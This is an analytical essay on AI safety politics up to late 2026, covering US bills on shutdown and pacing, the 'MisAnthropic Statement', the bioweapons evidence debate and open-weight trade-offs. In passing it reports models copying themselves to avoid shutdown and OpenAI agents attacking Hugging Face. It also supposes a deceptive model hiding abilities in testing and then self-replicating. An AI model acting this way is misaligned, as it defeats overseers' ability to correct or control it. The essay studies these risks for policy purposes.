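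The bill's main weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months, which would be mid-2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027. Amodei warned in September 2026 of a possible disaster within 6 to 12 months.

Amodei and Altman had both asked for some kind of limits in November, but neither request was an endorsement of SAFE. OpenAI's June blueprint conflicts with the bill on preemption, since Rep. Sara Jacobs called the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

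A more modest bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, directly addressed the pacing letter's request for tools. It would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can research and develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. A government can meet that request just by collecting data.

### A kill switch and a ban

Ted Lieu was one of the few politicians to sign the extinction statement in 2023. In July 2026 he and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which revives SB 1047's shutdown requirement. Developers would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

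The groups that endorsed the bill gave quite different reasons in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI saw it as a first step toward preventing extinction from superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's Hamza Chaudhry cited cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and models that had tried to copy themselves to avoid shutdown. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network thought a reliable way to stop AI systems would help American AI advance faster. An off switch appeals to all of them because it works in much the same way in any emergency.

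The drafters still had to decide which emergencies the bill would cover, and they seem to have left out the one that prompted it. Lieu's office presented the bill as a response to the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing and only systems a company offers to others. The attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model. FRONTIER's emergency orders would fit the attack better because they extend to internal use.

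Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest. In September they proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had written safety rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, proposes a permanent ban, which avoids Dean Ball's objection to setting conditions for lifting one. Its definition is a bigger problem. It covers a system that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first criterion sets a much lower bar than the 2025 superintelligence statement, and a system as good as an ordinary person at many office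 jobs might meet it.

*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, gives a different version of the criteria, listing a model's ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems, and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. Models in 2026 could already do the first two to some extent. Under either version, the ban might apply to existing products, which few signatories of the 2025 statement had in mind.

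### The White House accord

Trump preferred a voluntary agreement. The Associated Press reported that on 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all took part, though they had disagreed about SB 1047, the European code and pacing. They could agree more easily on this accord because nobody could enforce it in court.

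In early December the White House's "SI Force" gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. FRONTIER would instead have the government license the organisations that check the largest companies.

### What the safety groups asked for

On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the Senate. In the letter, which ARI (2026) published, they demanded that the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. They also demanded that independent evaluators examine advanced models before companies use them, internally or externally, and that states remain free to go beyond the federal rules.

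Both 2023 organisers backed it through their political arms or policy staff. The Center for AI Safety's Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute signed. Other signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, the Institute for Family Studies and Public Citizen. Malo Bourgon of MIRI signed as an individual, as did Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act.

They described the danger as "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential", which a consumer group could accept without being sure the danger was existential. Unlike the 2023 statements, their letter also specified who should write the rules, and a senator could check a bill against it. The original FRONTIER Act fails the letter's demand on state laws. The revised version still lacks binding federal standards. SAFE comes closest on all three demands.

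Not all the signatories insisted on everything they wanted. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that signed the letter, had praised the original FRONTIER Act, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan publicized that praise in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*.

Agreement was much easier on milder measures. The Center for AI Safety, the Association for Competitive Technology and the America First Policy Institute all endorsed a July bill to let companies and government share information about AI threats, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026). Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that large developers and safety advocates already overlapped on disclosure and third-party audits. The disputes began with government-set standards and preemption.

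Campaign money divided the companies too. People at OpenAI backed a political fund called Leading the Future, and Anthropic backed a rival, Public First. The OpenAI donations are somewhat weaker evidence of a company's position, since a donation from an executive is not a company decision. Transformer, the newsletter Hashim edits, expects AI spending to be much higher in the 2028 elections than in the midterms.

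### The MisAnthropic Statement

The sharpest break was over Anthropic's conduct. On 18 November, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, signed it, although the center had been proud to have Amodei's signature in 2023. According to Mint, the share sale raised $81.3 billion and valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion.

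The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public, of quietly weakening its safety pledges, and of lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. They conclude that people must reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". In a preamble, they say that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but that they chose Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company.

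The first charge has good support. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, and presented this as a possible competitive advantage. Mint reports that in September Claude accounted for more than 90% of the company's code contributions. Max Tegmark, who signed the statement, told The National that Anthropic's leaders warn of extinction in public but are "pedal to the metal" in private. But a securities filing is a public document, so the contrast is between what the company told citizens and what it told investors. Anthropic had also asked for legal limits on full self-improvement. A company determined to achieve it first, whatever the consequences, would be less likely to ask for such limits.

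It is fair to say that the safety pledges were weakened, but mostly not quietly. Anthropic openly dropped its pledge to pause and defended the decision in public. "Quietly" better describes the unexplained removal of cyber operations from its framework.

The evidence on the lobbying charge is the most mixed. The center alleged that Anthropic had tried to weaken bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight. Anthropic did press for cuts to SB 1047, but it later supported SB 53 and the Illinois law, which makes audits compulsory. Some of that record is self-interested, but a company that was only protecting itself would be unlikely to support an audit requirement.

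The branding charge depends largely on the other three. A sincerely careful company would also advertise its care, so the signatories needed to show that Anthropic's conduct fell well short of its advertising.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National. In February it defended staying in the race by arguing that stopping alone would let less careful companies set the pace. The signatories doubt the company's claim that it is racing reluctantly, and this argument gives no reason to believe that claim.

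Some of them also had ties to competitors. Hendrycks has advised Musk's xAI, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded it. These ties are a reason to check the charges carefully, though most rest on public documents.

Hinton, Bengio and Russell are not among the 92 people listed on the statement's website. The site does not say whom the organisers asked, so their absence is not evidence that they refused. Less than two months before the statement, Hinton and Bengio had published their paper on an intelligence explosion with Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder.

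### Agreement on an opponent

The signatories are a stranger mix than any in 2023. Nate Soares, president of MIRI, signed, and so did several leaders of PauseAI, who want AI development to stop. Guillaume Verdon, who posts as Beff Jezos, signed too. He is a leading voice of the accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Émile Torres, a philosopher who attacks the ideology behind much of the concern about extinction, also signed, as did the head of the Authors Guild. Another signatory was Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that OpenAI's agents, rather than Anthropic's, had attacked.

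People who disagreed about the danger could sign the same statement because it describes the danger only as something "Anthropic warns" about. Soares can sign because he thinks the warning is true, and Verdon can sign while thinking it false, because he would then see a company frightening the public to gain power. A third person could sign while caring only about the concentration of power, which the statement mentions alongside loss of control.

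The pattern of 2023 recurs in a weaker form. Signatories of the extinction statement had different threat models, but they had all at least endorsed the claim that AI posed a risk of extinction, though Bruce Schneier did so by mistake. Signatories of the MisAnthropic Statement agreed about a company, but did not have to believe that AI systems posed any danger.

They didn't have to agree on a policy either. The statement is a call to "reject" Anthropic's attempt to gain power, and rejecting it could mean refusing to buy the company's shares, regulating it or supporting its open-source competitors. Yampolskiy, who had welcomed the FRONTIER Act, signed alongside people who would probably fight it. If SAFE came to a vote, Soares and Verdon would presumably want opposite results, because it would limit the growth of AI for everyone, not just Anthropic.

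## Did mixing misuse with loss of control help or hurt the second concern?

Advocates who mainly feared losing control of AI spent three years campaigning beside people who mainly feared terrorists, hackers or the AI companies. Some of these advocates think the alliance got their concern heard, while others think it let officials deal with the more familiar threats and ignore loss of control.

If combining the two concerns helped, we would expect officials who began with weapons and hacking to have moved on to loss of control. If it hurt, we would expect them to have stopped at weapons and hacking, and advocates to have lost trust, allies or time by arguing about misuse. Both could be partly true, because an alliance can get a concern into a law even if the clause covering it is the law's weakest.

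### What loss of control gained

Misuse gave officials a reason to act that they already understood. A commenter on the forum post *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism* suggested that fear of AI-assisted bioweapons may have been a significant reason Britain and the United States took up AI policy at all. This is a guess, but it fits the 2023 texts, which described weapons in much more detail than anything else.

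Lori Trahan's record is stronger evidence. Worry about hacking persuaded her to back federal legislation in June 2026, and seven weeks later her FRONTIER Act also required companies to report models that deceive them. But the Hugging Face attack became public that same month, and it may have led her to add that requirement, rather than her earlier worry about hackers.

Other officials grew more concerned about misuse but not about loss of control. In the 2026 essay *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, the head of CeSIA, a think tank that briefs governments on AI risk, describes meetings with ministers' staff after Anthropic announced its Mythos model. The model's abilities made them take cyber risk more seriously, "but people stopped there". At the most recent G7 meeting, ministers included cyber and CBRN risks in their declaration but left out loss of control. The writer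 acknowledges a stake in the argument, since this kind of advocacy is CeSIA's work.

The best evidence that the pairing helped is in the wording of official texts. The Bletchley delegates paired the two risks in 2023, so even a government that cared only about misuse accepted language about loss of control. The AI Act's recitals repeat the delegates' phrase, and the EU code makes loss of control one of the four risks that companies must assess.

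Testing capacity built for misuse also helped with loss of control, though less than it might seem. The American centre is a better example than the British institute, which had loss of control among its priorities from the start. Howard Lutnick told the centre in 2025 to concentrate on cyber, biological and chemical risks, and by October 2026 it was publishing practices for incidents in which AI agents act without instructions.

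Some of the technical skills used to prevent misuse also apply to loss of control. *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk on the site of the research group FAR.AI, compares a person who jailbreaks a model with an AI system that sends another AI system a message to make it misbehave. In both cases the defender has to stop an input from producing bad behaviour, so practice against human attackers helps prepare a team for AI ones.

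A few allies broadened their concerns too. When the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, its letter was mostly about copied voices and lost work. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* reports that a later open letter showed more specific interest in existential risk. If advocates had talked only about runaway AI, they might never have gotten the union's attention.

### What loss of control lost

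Most of the early tests and thresholds, in governments and in companies, covered misuse. That doesn't mean loss of control would have received more of them if misuse had been left out. Testers had trouble measuring a model's intentions, and they would have had the same trouble if nobody had mentioned pathogens. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI decided against building frightening demonstrations partly because the abilities that worry it most "can't really be shown in a demo". If that is right, tests for those abilities would have been scarce anyway.

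Efforts to prevent misuse didn't benefit much from the combination either. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a cheap and long-advocated way to make biological attacks harder. Biden ordered federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains that Trump rescinded the order and that his administration then missed the deadline for a replacement, so in early 2026 nobody in the United States had to screen orders. If fear of misuse had dominated AI policy, one would expect a screening requirement to be about the first result.

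Fear of hostile users encouraged secrecy, as Kapoor and Narayanan predicted in 2023. Trump's June 2026 order set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. Security agencies also restrict some information about biological threats, and Transformer quotes Anthropic's complaint that this left it with "a limited understanding of the threat actors". Instructions for making a pathogen should stay secret, but if officials get used to keeping the results and methods of their tests secret too, outsiders will have a harder time checking claims about loss of control, where the evidence is already difficult to interpret.

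The evidence that misuse encouraged racing is weaker. The head of CeSIA saw "a big push for sovereignty in the EU" after Mythos, while safety seemed to become even less of a priority, but this is one person's impression. Companies were already racing for commercial reasons, and Hinton's 2023 remark that China would never stop was about a pause.

Critics also complain that vague warnings let companies look responsible without accepting any duties. The obvious example is Altman, who opposed SB 1047 a year after he signed the extinction statement. But specific promises didn't bind the companies much better. Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes that SB 1047's supporters saw the bill as formalising what most developers had already promised at the White House and in Seoul. Several of those developers opposed it anyway. They had already named the threats and accepted the tests, so they were objecting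 to making those commitments compulsory.

Naming weapons had one drawback that advocates seem not to have expected. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the bill's opponents claimed that it would encroach on the federal government's responsibility for national security. That argument is much easier to make about a bill on nerve agents and pathogens than about one on models that deceive their developers.

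### The dispute over bioweapons

The most damaging charge is that advocates exaggerated how much chatbots help people make biological weapons. There was very little evidence at first. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) set out several ways that language models might help an attacker, described the risks as "still largely speculative", and recommended experiments comparing AI with an ordinary internet search.

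Later that year, a forum essay called *Propaganda or Science* followed up the biorisk citations in a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had concluded that some models would be too dangerous to release openly. The essay proposes two tests for such a claim:

- *Substitution.* The model has to provide information that people couldn't easily find in a textbook or online.
- *Blocking.* Missing information has to be a real obstacle. If growing and handling the material makes up 99.9% of the difficulty, a better tutor removes at most the other 0.1%.

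None of the citations did well on these tests. The best were statements by Anthropic based on data that no outsider could see. Others led back to an experiment without a control group. The essay calls this an "illusion of evidence". It also accuses Open Philanthropy, which had funded almost all the papers the essay criticised, of paying for research that would reach the same answer whatever the facts were.

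The criticism of the evidence seems right, but the accusation about motives needs more support, because people who sincerely fear a new danger will also write about it before anyone has good data.

In the forum discussion *Will releasing the weights of large language models grant*, readers made a similar complaint about another paper. The researchers had found that a modified model could guide someone to a pathogen in 30 minutes, "if that user can recognize and ignore inaccurate responses". One reader replied that such a person would hardly need the model, and called the paper scaremongering. One of the paper's authors answered that its central claim was not about existing models.

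For a while the evidence favoured the sceptics. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack compared with having internet access alone, and cited a US government commission that had said much the same that January.

Then the models improved, and in the spring of 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, Transformer reports. That May, Anthropic turned on its stricter safeguards. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, the industry went from denying that its models had dangerous abilities to admitting that they might in only about three months. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now also said that their models might have such abilities.

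According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), experts still disagreed about the contribution of language models, and there was no known credible claim that AI had suggested a previously unknown route to a weapon.

The best experiment so far gives the sceptics some support. In early 2026 the nonprofit Active Site published a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks using either a mid-2025 model or the internet without AI. Only 5% to 7% of either group finished the three core tasks, and the model made no significant difference. Participants often named YouTube as their most useful resource. But if the groups were about equal in size, only four or five people in each finished, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also tested models that were several generations old by the end of 2026.

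Some advocates claimed more in 2023 than they could show, and parts of what they predicted look more plausible now. There is surprisingly little sign among officials that the overclaiming hurt the other concern. Lutnick, who wanted only "demonstrable" risks on his list, kept biosecurity and left out loss of control.

The public attacks on safety advocates were mostly about extinction. *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI*, a hostile article in the newsletter From the New World, complained about "unscientific Doomer billionaires" who believe in human extinction. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* mocked the same belief. Zoe Lofgren's remark that SB 1047 had "little evidentiary basis" could apply to both misuse and loss of control. Weak bioweapons papers probably hurt the advocates' standing with open-source developers, who read the citations and had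 something to lose, but with most other critics, pathogens were the more respectable part of the case.

### What advocates say about their own tactics

MIRI thinks the cautious approach can't succeed because policymakers compromise, so most bills meant to keep humanity alive will come out of the usual process too weak to do it. It expects governments to pass strong enough laws only if policymakers understand that misaligned, smarter-than-human systems would kill everyone, including their own children. It also claims that many people at other organisations privately agree but tell the public a "watered-down version". MIRI accepts that it may lose some invitations by being blunt.

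The first part of this argument has held up well. Between SB 1047 and SB 53, legislators cut the shutdown duty, the ban on risky releases and the largest fines, while Anthropic and others pushed for weaker requirements. But MIRI's argument also depends on the claim that plain talk of extinction would have produced stronger legislation, which no legislature has tested. Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence comes closest to what MIRI wants, but Congress had not passed it by December 2026.

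The CeSIA essay gives an example of the self-censorship MIRI complains about. About ten organisations, most of which had signed a call for international red lines on AI, drafted a joint submission to an official consultation. They worried that naming a risk would lead officials to dismiss the document before reading the rest, so the final version named none, not even cyberattacks. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission. It had earlier made a similar choice by removing the page about risks from its website, a decision its head now regrets.

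Mentioning neither pathogens nor runaway AI is a different mistake from mentioning both, which may lead officials to remember only the pathogens.

Zvi Mowshowitz declined to sign the pause letter but was glad it existed. In 2025 he wrote that being glad "was a mistake". He thinks the letter weakened the extinction statement that followed, and that opponents have used it ever since to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI, as if they had all wanted a pause. Reason did more or less that when it described the whole AI safety movement as having "pushed to pause AI research".

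His regret is about an unpopular demand, so it isn't evidence against mixing threats. He may also be blaming the letter too much, since Reason attacked the extinction statement in the same article even though that statement contained no demands.

Mowshowitz is less strict than MIRI about what a statement has to include. He praised the July 2026 pacing letter even though he wished it were more explicit about existential risk.

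### When the remedies conflict

Everything so far assumes that the solutions to misuse and loss of control are at least compatible. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that they may not be. They consider a future AI system that is better than people at virtually every intellectual task.

A misaligned AI system may try to take power, because power is useful for almost any goal. A system aligned with its users tries to do what they want, even if they want to dominate everyone else. A would-be dictator can't carry out a long plan with an unreliable system that might abandon it halfway through. Researchers who fix that unreliability make the system safer for its owner, but also more dangerous if the owner wants to seize power.

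People who want to misuse a model can also use the techniques that developers use to control it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce more of what the raters prefer. A company can use this to make a model refuse to help with weapons, and someone who steals the model can use the same technique with different ratings to make it help.

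Safety researchers also want AI systems to be *corrigible*, meaning that they let people correct them. But a corrigible system would accept corrections from anyone who seized it.

One answer to the claim that alignment *must* increase misuse is to align AI with everyone's interests, so that no one is left out and harmed. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that this defeats the claim, but doubt that it helps much in practice, because other people can retrain the system later. Companies already train their models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals.

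They do think some approaches should reduce one danger without increasing the other. Robustness research aims to keep a system's behaviour stable under hostile or unfamiliar inputs, which makes it harder to hijack without making it more obedient. AI control research looks for ways to stay safe even if a system tries to subvert its overseers. They are most hopeful about governance measures such as slowing races between developers, outside risk assessments, liability, and checks on who is using the most powerful systems.

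Even robustness has a drawback, which the paper mentions in a note. If developers give a perfectly robust system bad goals, nobody will be able to redirect it.

The argument is about systems that don't exist yet, and the two philosophers call it speculative. If they are right, the conflict is a smaller problem for the political coalitions than for the laboratories. Most of what the coalitions asked legislators for, including audits, incident reports and liability, is on the list of measures that serve both sides. Someone who mainly feared dictators would find it harder to agree to a large increase in government funding for alignment research.

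### Open weights under both threat models

The threat models of misuse and loss of control can give a government opposite answers on whether companies may publish the weights of a powerful model. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a 2025 forum post, examines the case of a model that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons.

On misuse, the post estimates that publishing such models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic comparable to COVID, which killed around 30 million people, by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year (0.001 × 30 million). Allowing for a higher probability and for worse pandemics, the post settles on about 100,000, with a lot of uncertainty. At $1 million to $10 million per life, the damage is between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year. A company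 can add safeguards to a model it runs on its own computers but can't recall a file people have already downloaded, so judged by misuse alone, it should keep the weights private.

Open weights might also reduce the risk of losing control of AI. Researchers outside the companies need a model's weights to study and retrain it, and open models show the public what AI can do. The post puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and the expected share of people killed, by takeover and other causes, at perhaps 20%. In a world of eight billion, that is 1.6 billion expected deaths. If open weights reduced that number by one part in 16,000, they would prevent 100,000 deaths, as many as a year of open release would cause. The post concludes that publishing the weights would probably do more good than harm, but it stops short of recommending this because publication would cause many deaths and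 the benefit is uncertain.

The conclusion depends almost entirely on the 30% figure. For someone who thinks a takeover is practically impossible, releasing the weights has no benefit to offset the deaths, so that person should want them kept private.

The loss-of-control answer is open to doubt even for people who accept the estimate. One commenter pointed out that safety researchers had hardly used the weights of DeepSeek's large open models and mostly worked with smaller ones, which would shrink the benefit. Another worried that a deceptive model might hide its abilities during testing, get its developer to publish it, and then copy itself across the internet. In the post's assessment, open release probably becomes bad on loss-of-control grounds as well once a model can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or can survive and copy itself without help.

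Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that keeping powerful models in a few companies' hands protects the public from terrorists but concentrates power in those companies, which can also lead to catastrophic misuse.

The post advises people who mainly fear a takeover not to campaign against open weights at this level, partly because a fight with supporters of open weights is "politically costly". SB 1047's sponsors had already run into some of this opposition. Developers of open models were among the bill's most determined opponents, though many of them might not have objected to a shutdown requirement that covered only the largest companies' own systems.

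Advocates can still agree on some measures. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* includes a contributor's proposal to set separate thresholds for access through a company's servers, commercial deployment and publishing the weights, with the strictest for steps that can't be undone. Developers could also leave virology out of the training data. The 2025 post's guess is that this would cut the risk from an open model by a factor of two or three, and it would do little harm to research on control.

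### How far loss of control got in official texts

The table scores official texts on four points. A text names loss of control if it refers to AI evading or escaping human control. It defines the term if a reader could tell what counts as loss of control. It sets a threshold if it states a level at which something happens, and it has a consequence if someone must act when that level is reached. The three state laws share a row because they use nearly the same definition.

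| Text | Named? | Defined? | Threshold? | Consequence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **White House commitments**, July 2023 | Partly, as self-replication | No | No | No, the tests were voluntary |
| **Executive Order 14110**, October 2023 | Yes | Partly | No | Partly: compulsory reports, which did not have to cover deception |
| **Bletchley Declaration**, November 2023 | Yes | No | No | No |
| **UK institute's launch paper**, November 2023 | Yes | Partly, by examples | No | No |
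| **Lutnick's instructions to CAISI**, June 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| **EU code of practice**, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Partly: companies set their own levels | Yes, for companies that sign |
| **California, New York and Illinois laws**, 2025–26 | Yes | Partly | Yes, in casualties or damage | Yes: published plans, incident reports, fines |
| **Trump's order on frontier models**, June 2026 | No | No | No | No |
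| **American centre's incident practices**, October 2026 | Yes | Yes | Partly: "significant" uninstructed actions | No, the practices are voluntary |

Officials were much more willing to name loss of control than to act on it. Six of the nine rows have a clear yes for naming it, but only two for defining it, one for setting a threshold and two for attaching a consequence.

In 2023, biological weapons received more specific treatment than loss of control. Biden's order gave biological models their own computation threshold and made companies report any model tests related to biological weapons. By 2025, the texts backed by law treated the two dangers alike. The state laws apply the same casualty threshold to both, and the EU code puts both through the same procedure. This suggests that misuse did not permanently displace loss of control as a policy concern.

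The state laws' good score may overstate their practical effect. Mission Local reports that at a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She added that when the law passed, no frontier company had met its incident-reporting thresholds.

### Elections, lobbying and incidents

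The tally can't show whether mixing the threats helped, because every text in it was written after advocates had begun presenting them together. There is no country for comparison where advocates spoke only about loss of control and the government responded to that alone. Drafters also copied from other texts, so the tally can count a single successful clause several times.

The closest comparison is between Britain and the United States. Both governments heard warnings in 2023 that mixed misuse with loss of control, and both later changed hands in elections. Peter Kyle renamed the British institute but kept its research on control, while Lutnick left the subject off the American centre's list. Since both countries heard the same message, it can't by itself explain the opposite results, and what the new governments wanted from AI policy probably mattered more.

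Lobbying clearly mattered in California. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* acknowledges that some of the disagreement over SB 1047 was honest, but identifies several false claims by opponents, including claims about the scope of the shutdown duty and what the bill meant by perjury. Advocates who warned only about loss of control would have faced the same opponents, perhaps with fewer allies.

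Industry lobbying didn't always keep loss of control out of policy, though. The CeSIA essay cites the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which counted 97 senior European Commission meetings on AI in 2023, 84 of them with industry. The EU code still made loss of control a compulsory risk to address, while discrimination, which the rights groups had fought to include, moved down the list.

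The incidents of 2026 are the hardest rival cause to separate out. After the Hugging Face attack, company employees wrote a letter about loss of control that didn't mention misuse, and members of Congress drafted bills on shutdown and pacing. The attack involved no terrorist, so they could use it to explain why a government should act without having to bring up terrorism.

But interest had been growing before OpenAI disclosed the attack. The CeSIA essay, published before the disclosure, counted 40 sitting members of Congress who had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work), up from a handful in early 2023. Most had only mentioned the subject, and the essay counted about three who understood it as well as its author hoped.
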